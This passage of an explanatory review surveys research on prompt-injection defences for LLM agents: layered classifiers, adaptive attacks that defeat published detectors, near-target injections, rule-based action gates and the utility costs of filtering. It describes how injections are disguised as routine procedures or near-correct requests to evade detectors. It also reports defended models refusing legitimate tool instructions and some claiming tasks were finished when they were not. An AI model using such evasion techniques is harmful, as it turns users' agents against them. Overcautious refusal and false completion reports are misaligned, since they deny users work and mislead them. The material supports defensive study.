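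They explain this with a bound on how much such a layer can improve on blocking everything it receives. The layer's verdict matters only for inputs that reach it and that a "benign" verdict would release, so it can add at most one correct decision for each harmless input in that group. The bound assumes that the layer's verdict on one input doesn't affect how the system treats others. In BARBICAN, all 152 prompts in the group were attacks, so even a perfect classifier would have done no better than blocking everything.

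Two further tests were consistent with the bound. A tokenization fault had made the classifier rank attacks below harmless prompts more often than not. Fixing it raised the classifier's AUC from 0.39 to 0.86, but the share of attacks that the whole gateway caught fell from 80.7 to 80.3 percent. The repaired classifier labelled more prompts "benign", and the only prompts that this label could release were attacks.

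When Prompt Guard 2 replaced the classifier, it correctly classified 202 of the borderline prompts as harmless, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed overall. The same model changed 1,015 decisions when it was used in an earlier layer, which helps decide which prompts count as borderline. The gateway then caught slightly more attacks, 81.3 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 4.2 to 3.7 percent.

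Ablation isn't always this misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which about half the borderline prompts were attacks and the rules let many harmless ones through. The final classifier made 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would have, and removal and substitution gave effects of similar size. A developer therefore needs to know what share of a layer's inputs are attacks and how many harmless ones it can release. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defences and found that none reported that share, although 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating parts. BARBICAN is their own system and the tests only classified prompts, so it remains unknown how often deployed agents have this problem.

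### A four-part defence for teams of agents

Some stacks have produced large reductions. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, on three models, and reported the highest success rate among the models. Four defences together reduced the average from 31.2 to 4.2 percent:

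- Each agent signs its messages and attaches a record of where the content came from.
- A filter checks the format and length of every message between agents and looks for instructions.
- Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication.

These parts work in different ways, so their failures should be less alike than those of several LLM judges. A limit on tools still holds when a text filter misses an attack. The signatures are less convincing as protection, because a compromised agent can validly sign a message containing the attacker's instructions. Any protection against such messages has to come from the record of where their content originated.

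The table shows success rates for the four groups of attacks:

| Attack route | Before | Best single defence | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User input (3 kinds) | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs (4 kinds) | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4 kinds) | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent (3 kinds) | 28% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Weighted by the number of attack kinds, the "before" column averages about 31 percent, as reported, but the last column averages 3.2 percent, not the reported 4.2. Some entries also don't fit the stated number of attempts. Four kinds of attack with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2 percent of 200 is 2.4 successes, which isn't a whole number. Paul and Nandy may have averaged over repeated runs, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether the defences failed independently.

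The message filter's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent. A workflow in Paul and Nandy's tests involves 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, about 29 percent of harmless workflows would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy give no figures for completed tasks, so the effect on the agents' work is unknown. They also fixed the attack texts before the final tests, so the attacks weren't revised to defeat the four defences together.

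### A three-layer chatbot and its false alarms

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports another large reduction. Its customer-support chatbot retrieves company documents to answer questions. Layer 1 screens the user's message. Layer 2 scans the retrieved documents, labels each part of the context by source, and adds an instruction telling the model which sources to obey. Layer 3 checks the response before the user receives it.

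Averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent. The best single-layer defence in the comparison left attack success at 38.6 percent. But only 100 of the 284 test attacks came through documents, and the other 184 were in the user's own message.

The test may also have been fairly easy. About half of the attacks were paraphrases of others in the dataset. Unless the researchers put each attack and its paraphrases in the same set when they split the data into training and test sets, Layer 1's classifier had trained on close variants of the test attacks. The harmless examples were ordinary search questions, which contain few instructions.

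Ahmed and colleagues also say that the combined effect of the layers exceeds the sum of their individual contributions, and take this as a sign that the layers complement one another. Whether this follows depends on how they measure a contribution. If it is the protection lost when a layer is removed, overlap alone can produce this result, as in the earlier example of two filters credited with 4.5 points each. If it is the reduction in successful attacks from using a layer alone, the combined effect can exceed the sum only if the layers affect one another. Otherwise, two filters that stop 30 and 20 percent of attacks on the same inputs can stop at most 50 percent together.

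The layers in this chatbot interact. Layer 1 can rewrite the user's message and pass a warning to Layer 3, and Layer 2 changes the context the model uses to write its response. These interactions also matter for false alarms. Adding a blocking rule can't reduce false alarms if all the other rules receive the same inputs and keep the same thresholds, because they will still block everything they blocked before. If a full stack has fewer false alarms than two of its layers, calling the filters "complementary" doesn't fully explain the reduction.

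The full stack could raise fewer false alarms than Layers 1 and 3 together, because Layer 2 acts before Layer 3. Suppose a product guide contains a sentence that looks like an instruction. If Layer 2 removes that passage, the model responds normally and Layer 3 lets the response through. Without Layer 2, the model might follow the sentence and write an odd response, which Layer 3 would block. Layer 1's rewriting could similarly mean that the full stack raises fewer false alarms than Layers 2 and 3.

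Under the same conditions, adding Layer 3 can't produce fewer false positives than Layers 1 and 2 alone. Those layers produce the same response whether or not Layer 3 follows, and Layer 3 can only block that response or send it for review. A lower false positive rate would have to come from changed settings or variation between runs. Responses can vary between runs even when a model always picks its most likely next token. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts this way and found that 6.3 percent of responses differed.

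The chatbot's false-alarm test used 224 harmless questions, so each false alarm adds about 0.45 percentage points to a model's rate. To explain a lower rate for the full stack, the researchers would need to compare the set-ups question by question and check whether the model's context or response had changed.

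## What happens when attackers adapt

Most of the tests described so far used attack texts that researchers had fixed in advance. A real attacker can try a text, see what happens and change it. An adaptive attack is one revised in this way against a particular defence.

A low attack success rate on a fixed list shows only that the defence stops the texts on that list. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of the emails that could persuade the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account. It would do very well on a random sample of those emails, but an attacker needs only one from the other 1 percent and can keep searching until one turns up. ProtectAI and Meta publish their classifiers, so the attacker can search on a private copy and send only an email that has already passed. The operator would see a single attempt, so a limit on emails per sender wouldn't help.

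### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as false alarms in a whole task. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 63 percent over 100 attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
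| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 5 percent, *p* can be at most about 0.05 percent. By the 3/*N* rule used earlier for false alarms, a developer would need nearly 6,000 independent attempts without a success to support the claim that *p* is that low. AgentDojo's first version has 629 attack cases, about a tenth of that number.

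Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Shade, an adaptive testing tool from the company Gray Swan, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, with a 4.7 percent chance of success each, the rate would have been 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

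The likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others. If every attempt has a 1 percent chance in every case, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds in 63 percent of cases. If attacks always succeed in one case in 100 and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate is also 1 percent, but further attempts don't raise it. A developer therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly. The Opus 4.5 figures illustrate this pattern but may not match current agents, because Anthropic has since released several newer models.

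An attacker who learns between attempts can do better than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave LLM attackers up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker could see the defending model's earlier responses, while the defender treated each round as new. The success rate was 0 to 1 percent in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent within 15 rounds. If each attempt were independent and had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only 14 percent of the time. The upper end of the observed range therefore suggests that the attackers learned something, although first-round rates this low are hard to measure precisely.

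Models with similar overall rates can also differ widely in a single scenario. Attacks succeeded 8.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 percent against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60 percent against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. The choice of attacker matters too, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

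### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero. Every attack followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how well they work against the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

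- **Gradient search** uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking LLM. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and GRPO then updated its parameters.
- **Evolutionary search** has an LLM rewrite earlier attempts, eight at a time, while a second LLM scores the results from 1 to 10.
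- **Human testers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, across 40 challenges.

The table gives the results of the automated searches against the ten prompt injection defences:

| Type | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added prompting | Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text | over 95% |
| Added prompting | Repeating the user's request after outside text | over 95% |
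| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Secret check | DataSentinel | bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the two prompting defences, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate. The two jailbreak defences also failed at least 96 percent of the time.

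The last two defences in the table rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside content, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON attributes them to the outside content. The search got past MELON by finding injections that took effect only in the real run. It found some of these by chance, and many more once it had a description of the defence.

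A better threshold is unlikely to fix the detectors' failure, because many successful injections did not openly tell the agent to abandon its task. They presented the malicious action as a routine company procedure or as a step the agent had to complete first. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also flag many genuine procedures. The supplier's reminder that scored 0.84 raised the same problem, but now the attacker writes the malicious email to score lower than the reminder.

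These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attack methods varied. The AgentDojo tests used only 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker generous computing power and, in attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score for each attempt. They wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A detector that takes days of searching to evade may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose.

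Human testers eventually beat every challenge. On a selected set of these, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the testers as a group succeeded in all of them. A challenge counted as beaten if any one tester succeeded. A defence can therefore withstand an automated search and still be breakable.

Training against an attacker that keeps learning, as RETA does, may protect better against adaptive attacks than training on a fixed collection of attacks. But RETA's low attack success rates came from its developers' own tests, and most of the near-zero results that Nasr and colleagues overturned also came from tests by the defences' own developers.

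### A simple sanitiser and four benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a simple defence can do well against fixed attacks. They placed two LLM filters, which they call firewalls, between an agent and its tools. The first removes unnecessary private information from the agent's tool calls. The second, the sanitiser, reads each tool result alongside the user's request and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injection. Neither filter requires training.

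The sanitiser alone gave these results with GPT-4o, in percent:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sanitiser | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, sanitiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 57.7 | 0 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| τ-bench with added attacks | 56.1 | 0 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| InjecAgent | 8.3 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8 | 16.3 | 72.8 | 64.3 |

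Adding the first filter on AgentDojo reduced benign utility to 58.4 percent without improving security, since attack success was already zero. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3 percent of attacks succeeded, which contradicts Bhagwatkar and colleagues' claim of "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. They attribute these successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack even if the tool does something harmless.

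They took the results partly as evidence that the benchmarks were too easy, and examined how each one works. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them. When they let the agent choose freely, attack success against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6 to 9.3 percent, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from the test's design. The benchmark also gives full marks for usefulness to an agent that calls every available tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all.

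In AgentDojo, some injections replace information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't complete it. Some of the benchmark's checks are also too rigid. One fails an agent that sends the right message plus another, because it requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox. Correcting these problems raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9 to 72.2 percent. Published AgentDojo results may therefore make attacks look more disruptive than they are.

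The stronger test used AgentDojo's Slack tasks and had three stages, each applied only where the earlier ones had failed. The first used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy. In the third, an LLM that knew the defence revised the attack up to ten times using feedback. They compared the sanitiser with PromptArmor, which looks for injected passages and deletes them. The figures are percentage points of attack success added at each stage:

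| Defence | Existing attack | Disguised templates | Adaptive attacker | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitiser | 0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

The sanitiser did much better overall, probably because it rewrites the whole result and doesn't have to locate the injection exactly. But the adaptive attacker gained more against the sanitiser than against PromptArmor, even as a share of the remaining cases (roughly one-fifth compared with one-eighth). PromptArmor's remaining cases were probably harder, because a much more damaging second stage had already failed on them. The attacker had only ten revisions per case, so 30 percent is best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

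### Injections that resemble the user's task

Attackers can also change what they ask for. Many benchmark injections request something unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password while the agent is paying a bill. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies near-target injections, which ask for the result the user wants with one harmful or incorrect change. In one of its banking cases, the user wants a recurring payment of 50, and the attacker wants the same payment to the same recipient for 51.

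They built their benchmark, NTBench, in three steps:

1. An LLM receives the task and a correct result, and proposes similar but wrong or harmful results, each with an instruction meant to bring it about.
2. Automated checks remove proposals that would be acceptable answers, and human reviewers audit a sample of those that remain.
3. The software runs the task with and without the injection. It counts a success only if the specified change appears with the injection and not without it.

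Each model faced three attempts per case. Gong and colleagues fixed these in advance and gave every model the same ones, so the attacks did not adapt to any model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Unrelated" refers to injections drawn from existing benchmarks:

| Model | Language tasks: unrelated | Incorrect | Harmful | AgentDojo: unrelated | Incorrect | Harmful |
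| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |

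Both kinds of near-target injection succeeded more often than unrelated ones against every model. Meta-SecAlign, which had already failed against the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues, did badly here even without a search. Attempts were again correlated. On language tasks, a single incorrect-target attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 15.9 percent of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent expected if attempts were independent.

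Near-target injections are probably hard for suspicion scores to detect, though Gong and colleagues didn't test any filters. Like the forged payment requests discussed earlier, an email asking the invoice assistant to pay the supplier $1,300 instead of $1,200 looks much like a genuine one. A surprise score based on the order of the agent's actions wouldn't help, because the order is the same whatever the amount. Comparing the run with the user's request may not help much either, because the assistant is still paying the right supplier.

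One of their measurements supports this explanation. They compared the probability Meta-SecAlign assigned to each result the attacker wanted with the probability it assigned to the correct result. In the median case, the gap was 53 to 74 percent smaller for incorrect targets than for unrelated ones, and 45 to 61 percent smaller for harmful targets. A score based on how improbable the output is would therefore give a much weaker signal.

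The practical harm is harder to judge. Another of the targets is to make a user's payment one day late, which gains an attacker little, and someone who wants money sent to their own account has to change the recipient. Gong and colleagues leave open whether the method helps an attacker with a fixed goal. They also check success differently for the two kinds of attack on agents. A near-target attack succeeds if the agent calls the specified tool with the specified values, while the unrelated attacks must produce the intended change in the simulated world.

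### Rules that ignore the wording

The main alternative to judging text is to let rules outside the model decide which actions may run, as CaMeL's policies do. For the invoice assistant, software could compare every proposed payment with the company's ledger and allow it only if the supplier, account number and amount match an approved invoice. This check doesn't depend on the email's wording or on a trust score that a patient attacker could build up. If the ledger is right and the rule covers every way to move money, the chance of paying an unlisted account is zero, however many times the attacker tries. The rule would also stop the $1,300 payment, because it checks the amount.

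*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on agents that help run computer networks. It contains 130 scenarios, including 80 in which a ticket, log or chat message contains an injection. Half of the injections are crude and half imitate workplace messages, for example by falsely claiming that a manager has approved a change. In each scenario, the agent proposes one action. If that action would change a device's configuration, the gate checks a separate change-management record for approval, an open maintenance window, a request number, and the right tool, device and change. If any check fails, the software runs a safe action instead, such as fetching logs.

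They ran the 80 attack scenarios on three small models, for 240 runs in all:

| Defence | Unsafe actions | Useful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| Second LLM call that checks the action | 10.0% | 84.6% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| Gate that checks trusted records | 0% | 99.2% |

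The ban covered only configuration changes, so it missed every attack that tried to obtain sensitive information about the network's layout. It also blocked all the legitimate changes in a separate set of approved requests, while the gate allowed them all. The second LLM call never received the injected text, but it also had no access to the approval records, so it could not check whether a change was authorised.

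There were no unsafe actions in 240 runs, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.58 percent on the rate of unsafe actions. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they are the same 80 scenarios on three models. More importantly, the result follows largely from the design, because none of the attacks came with a matching approval record, so a gate that worked as intended had to block every unauthorised change. The gate also rejected all 90 records in which Shayoni and colleagues had altered one or more details. These tests show that the rule works when its records are accurate, but they don't cover an attacker who can alter the records or an agent that takes several steps.

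### Leaks and permitted harms

Narisetty and colleagues reviewed seven designs of this general kind, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. Some of these designs also isolate outside text in a model without tools. The reviewers note that most of the published results for the seven designs come from tests against fixed attacks, as the results for detectors once did.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. An LLM writes the permissions and can extend them during a task, so they wrote an injection that presents the malicious action as necessary and already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in an average of 25.8 percent of cases. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded in 4.2 percent and the adaptive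 attack in 2.6 percent.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard attack is a weak test of a defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording aimed at the permission-writing model was also less persuasive to the agent. They tried only one hand-written template, and in one of the three groups no attack worked even without a defence. They describe the results as preliminary, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this design. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5 and 4.2 percent, for their own adaptive attacks.

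An attacker who can't defeat a rule with any wording can still cause harm in several ways, such as by finding a damaging action that the rules permit. If the assistant may pay any approved invoice, an injection could make it pay one that the company is disputing. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, but they name this as their next experiment.

The rules also don't stop an injection that only changes the text the assistant writes. Such an injection could lead the assistant to summarise a contract wrongly, and the user might then sign it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from the system's goals.

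Information can also leak through permitted actions. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier a standard message only if the company's bank balance is above $10,000. The message doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above $10,000. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind against their own system. In one, the attacker triggers an error and learns hidden information from how the program responds. A rule that checks only the values passed to a tool would miss these leaks.

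The labels that separate trusted from untrusted content can also be wrong. Most designs trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from an attacker's web page. FIDES treats unlabelled content as trusted by default, so one forgotten label can let untrusted content pass as trusted.

Some tasks require letting outside text influence an action. If the user asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the sender has to be able to determine the entry. CaMeL and RTBAS, another of the reviewed systems, ask the user to approve the action in such cases, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the model.

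## What filtering costs in completed tasks

A filter can stop an attack and still leave the user's task undone, and it can spoil tasks that nobody attacked. For the invoice assistant, this can happen in four ways:

- **Missing evidence.** The filter deletes the email that states the amount due, so the assistant has to guess or give up.
- **Refusal of legitimate instructions.** The bank emails a one-time code with a request to enter it, and the assistant ignores the request.
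- **Altered answers that look complete.** The user asks for a translation of the supplier's contract, and the translation silently omits a clause that sounded like an order.
- **Added time and tokens.** A second model reads every email before the assistant does.

Attack success rate measures none of these. Benign utility measures the first two only if the test tasks depend on content that the filter removes, and it often misses the third.

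### When the suspicious text is the evidence

Security analysts use LLM agents to read alerts, logs and tickets about possible break-ins and to list indicators of compromise, such as the web addresses, IP addresses and file fingerprints that an intruder left behind. A filter that removes suspicious strings may remove the indicators the analyst asked for.

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) measured this loss in *StateFence*. Their benchmark has four tasks: rating an alert's severity, summarising an incident, recommending a response and extracting indicators. Each task has 64 cases, all containing an attack, and they ran every case on four models, for 1,024 evaluations. One defence, the full firewall, searches the evidence for instruction-like text and deletes every line that matches. It passes on the rest as facts of at most 400 characters, each with its source and trust level.

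Another route first copies everything that looks like an indicator from the original evidence. It undoes common disguises, such as "hxxp" for "http", and gives the model these strings as evidence, separately from the cleaned text. The table shows the share of extraction cases that each model completed:

| Model | No defence | Full firewall | Route that preserves indicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
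| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.44% | 57.81% | 98.44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 60.94% | 40.62% | 90.63% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 92.19% | 39.06% | 95.31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.44% | 46.88% | 96.88% |

Claude failed 1 of 64 cases without a defence and 27 with the firewall. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares count every failed case as a successful attack, so Claude's published attack success rate rises from 1.56 to 42.19 percent with the firewall, even though the firewall caused the extra failures.

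The firewall is a blunt filter, deliberately chosen as a mismatch for this task. On every model, the best of three public filters also tested did at least as well as no defence. Removing suspicious text without doing anything else also made all four models rate alert severity less accurately, and Claude's success fell from 46.88 to 26.56 percent. Hand-written severity rules raised it well above the undefended level, but those rules look for specific patterns in the test scenarios, such as an encoded command on a finance department computer.

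### Memory defences without an attack

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so the cost of a defence on clean traffic matters more than its cost during attacks. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this for four defences against memory poisoning:

- Sanitisation checks each new message against eight patterns of known injection phrases.
- Provenance checking blocks messages that didn't come from the user.
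- Anomaly detection asks an LLM whether each new message is suspicious.
- A reranker asks an LLM whether to trust each memory that the agent retrieves to answer a question.

The test used the first 150 messages of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, with 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as both the agent and the LLM inside the defences. Accuracy changes are in percentage points:

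| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains it measured are as uncertain as small losses would be. Blocking a message changes which memories the agent extracts from later messages, so the agent answered from different memories with anomaly detection than it did in the baseline. Provenance checking blocked nothing because every message in the data counted as the user's, but accuracy on one conversation still changed by 9 points.

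An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the reranker condition used a different model to answer questions than the baseline did. When Bhowmik made the same model change without any defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, so the change explains about two-thirds of the reported drop. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from chance.

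Much of the reranker's effect didn't show up in accuracy. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of the questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and they found a reason in the content for only two of the drops. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those 26 drops coincided with a right answer becoming wrong. An agent can often answer a question about an old conversation with one memory in ten missing, but it can't make a payment without the account number.

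The reranker probably made these mistakes because it judged each memory without access to the question or the memory's source message. It also judged memories again at every retrieval, so it dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the source message, which would use more tokens.

The low token overhead also depends on the set-up. Each check covered one short message or memory, while the agent used tokens to extract memories and answer questions. AgentSentry, which repeats the agent's own steps, more than doubled the average time on harmless tasks in its developers' tests. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's routes add no model calls because they use fixed rules before and after the agent's single call.

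### Instructions that the agent should follow

LoCoMo's conversations contain few instructions that an agent has to follow, whereas every AgentDyn task depends on at least one. Like ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard failed on AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4o's benign utility from 53 to 10 percent.

Agents that work in a command line have the same problem. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests these agents with both useful cues and distracting instructions. SIC, which uses a second LLM to clean tool outputs, reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed the distracting instructions from 0.65 to 0.03, but it also reduced the agent's task capability from 0.36 to 0.01. Task Shield, which compares tool outputs with the user's task, reduced the rate to 0.07 and kept the agent's score for telling cues from distractions close to the baseline, but two other models did not show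 the same benefit.

A model trained to resist injections can also learn to distrust tool outputs, even without a filter. Dhouib and colleagues studied models trained this way. In one task, a user asks the agent to change an account password, and the service emails a verification code. The original model reads the code from the inbox and changes the password. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although the user told it to complete the task without help.

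They attribute this to training that constantly pushes the model not to follow injected directions in tool outputs, but pushes it much less to follow legitimate ones. Refusing all directions from tools is then an easy way to do well in training.

Dhouib and colleagues' most direct evidence is a set of 11 harmless tasks, seven run with Gemma and four with Nemotron. The original models completed all 11. Models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce fixed responses, completed none. Models trained with SecAlign++, which teaches a model to prefer responses to the user's task over responses to the injection, completed five. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is. In some cases the agent claimed to have finished, which is worse than a refusal because a user who had asked it to invite a collaborator,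 for example, would believe the invitation had gone out.

They also measured how far training changed the models' general behaviour. They took 500 harmless questions that the original model answered correctly, and at each position in its answers they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

drift = average of Σ *p*_original × ln(*p*_original / *p*_trained)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is zero if the models' predictions are identical. Drift was about 0.044 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.029 after preference training. None of the 500 questions involved tools, so this measure detects a change in the model but not distrust of tool outputs in particular.

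### How RAISED preserves useful guidance

The training method that Dhouib and colleagues propose, RAISED, uses the original model as its own teacher:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small simulated tasks, many of which require the agent to follow guidance from a tool.
2. The same frozen model solves the tasks, and software checks that it succeeded.
3. The frozen model, now playing the attacker, writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.
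4. A second copy trains on the successful runs, with and without the injections. In both versions, its target is the set of next-token probabilities that the frozen model gave without the injection.

Because the verification code and other useful guidance appear in both versions, the trained copy learns to disregard only the injection. In the drift test, this kind of training scored 0.001. The full method gave these results with Gemma, in percent:

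| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | Under attack | Attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | Under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

SecAlign++ and RAISED stopped about the same share of attacks, but on AgentDyn SecAlign++ lost 16 points of benign utility and RAISED lost less than 2. Resisting these attacks therefore does not require over-distrust. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and developers can use RAISED only on models whose parameters they can train. RAISED also copies the original model's mistakes along with its useful behaviour.

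### Answers that look complete

When an agent skips a verification code, the failure is visible because the password doesn't change, but a sentence missing from a translation is much harder to notice. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark for detecting such omissions. An accompanying note, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants product reviews translated into Spanish. One review includes a planted sentence meant to dictate the output. A model that drops the sentence produces a fluent translation and counts as secure, but it hasn't translated the whole text.

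Each of SecFid's 1,168 test cases includes a planted question that changes the output differently depending on how the model handles it. In one case, the model must list every university in a document that also contains a question asking which state Stanford is in. If the output contains "California", the model answered the question. If the list includes Stanford, the model treated the question as part of the document, which is correct here. If the list contains only the other universities, the model ignored the question. The cases cover counting, extraction, translation and editing.

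Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models, reasoning settings and defences. The four defences all change how the model itself handles text, so this isn't a test of filters that screen text beforehand. SecAlign uses preference training, ISE and ASIDE change the model's architecture to separate instructions from data, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially optimised tokens to the input. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

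| Defence | Obeyed the question | Ignored it | Treated it as data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

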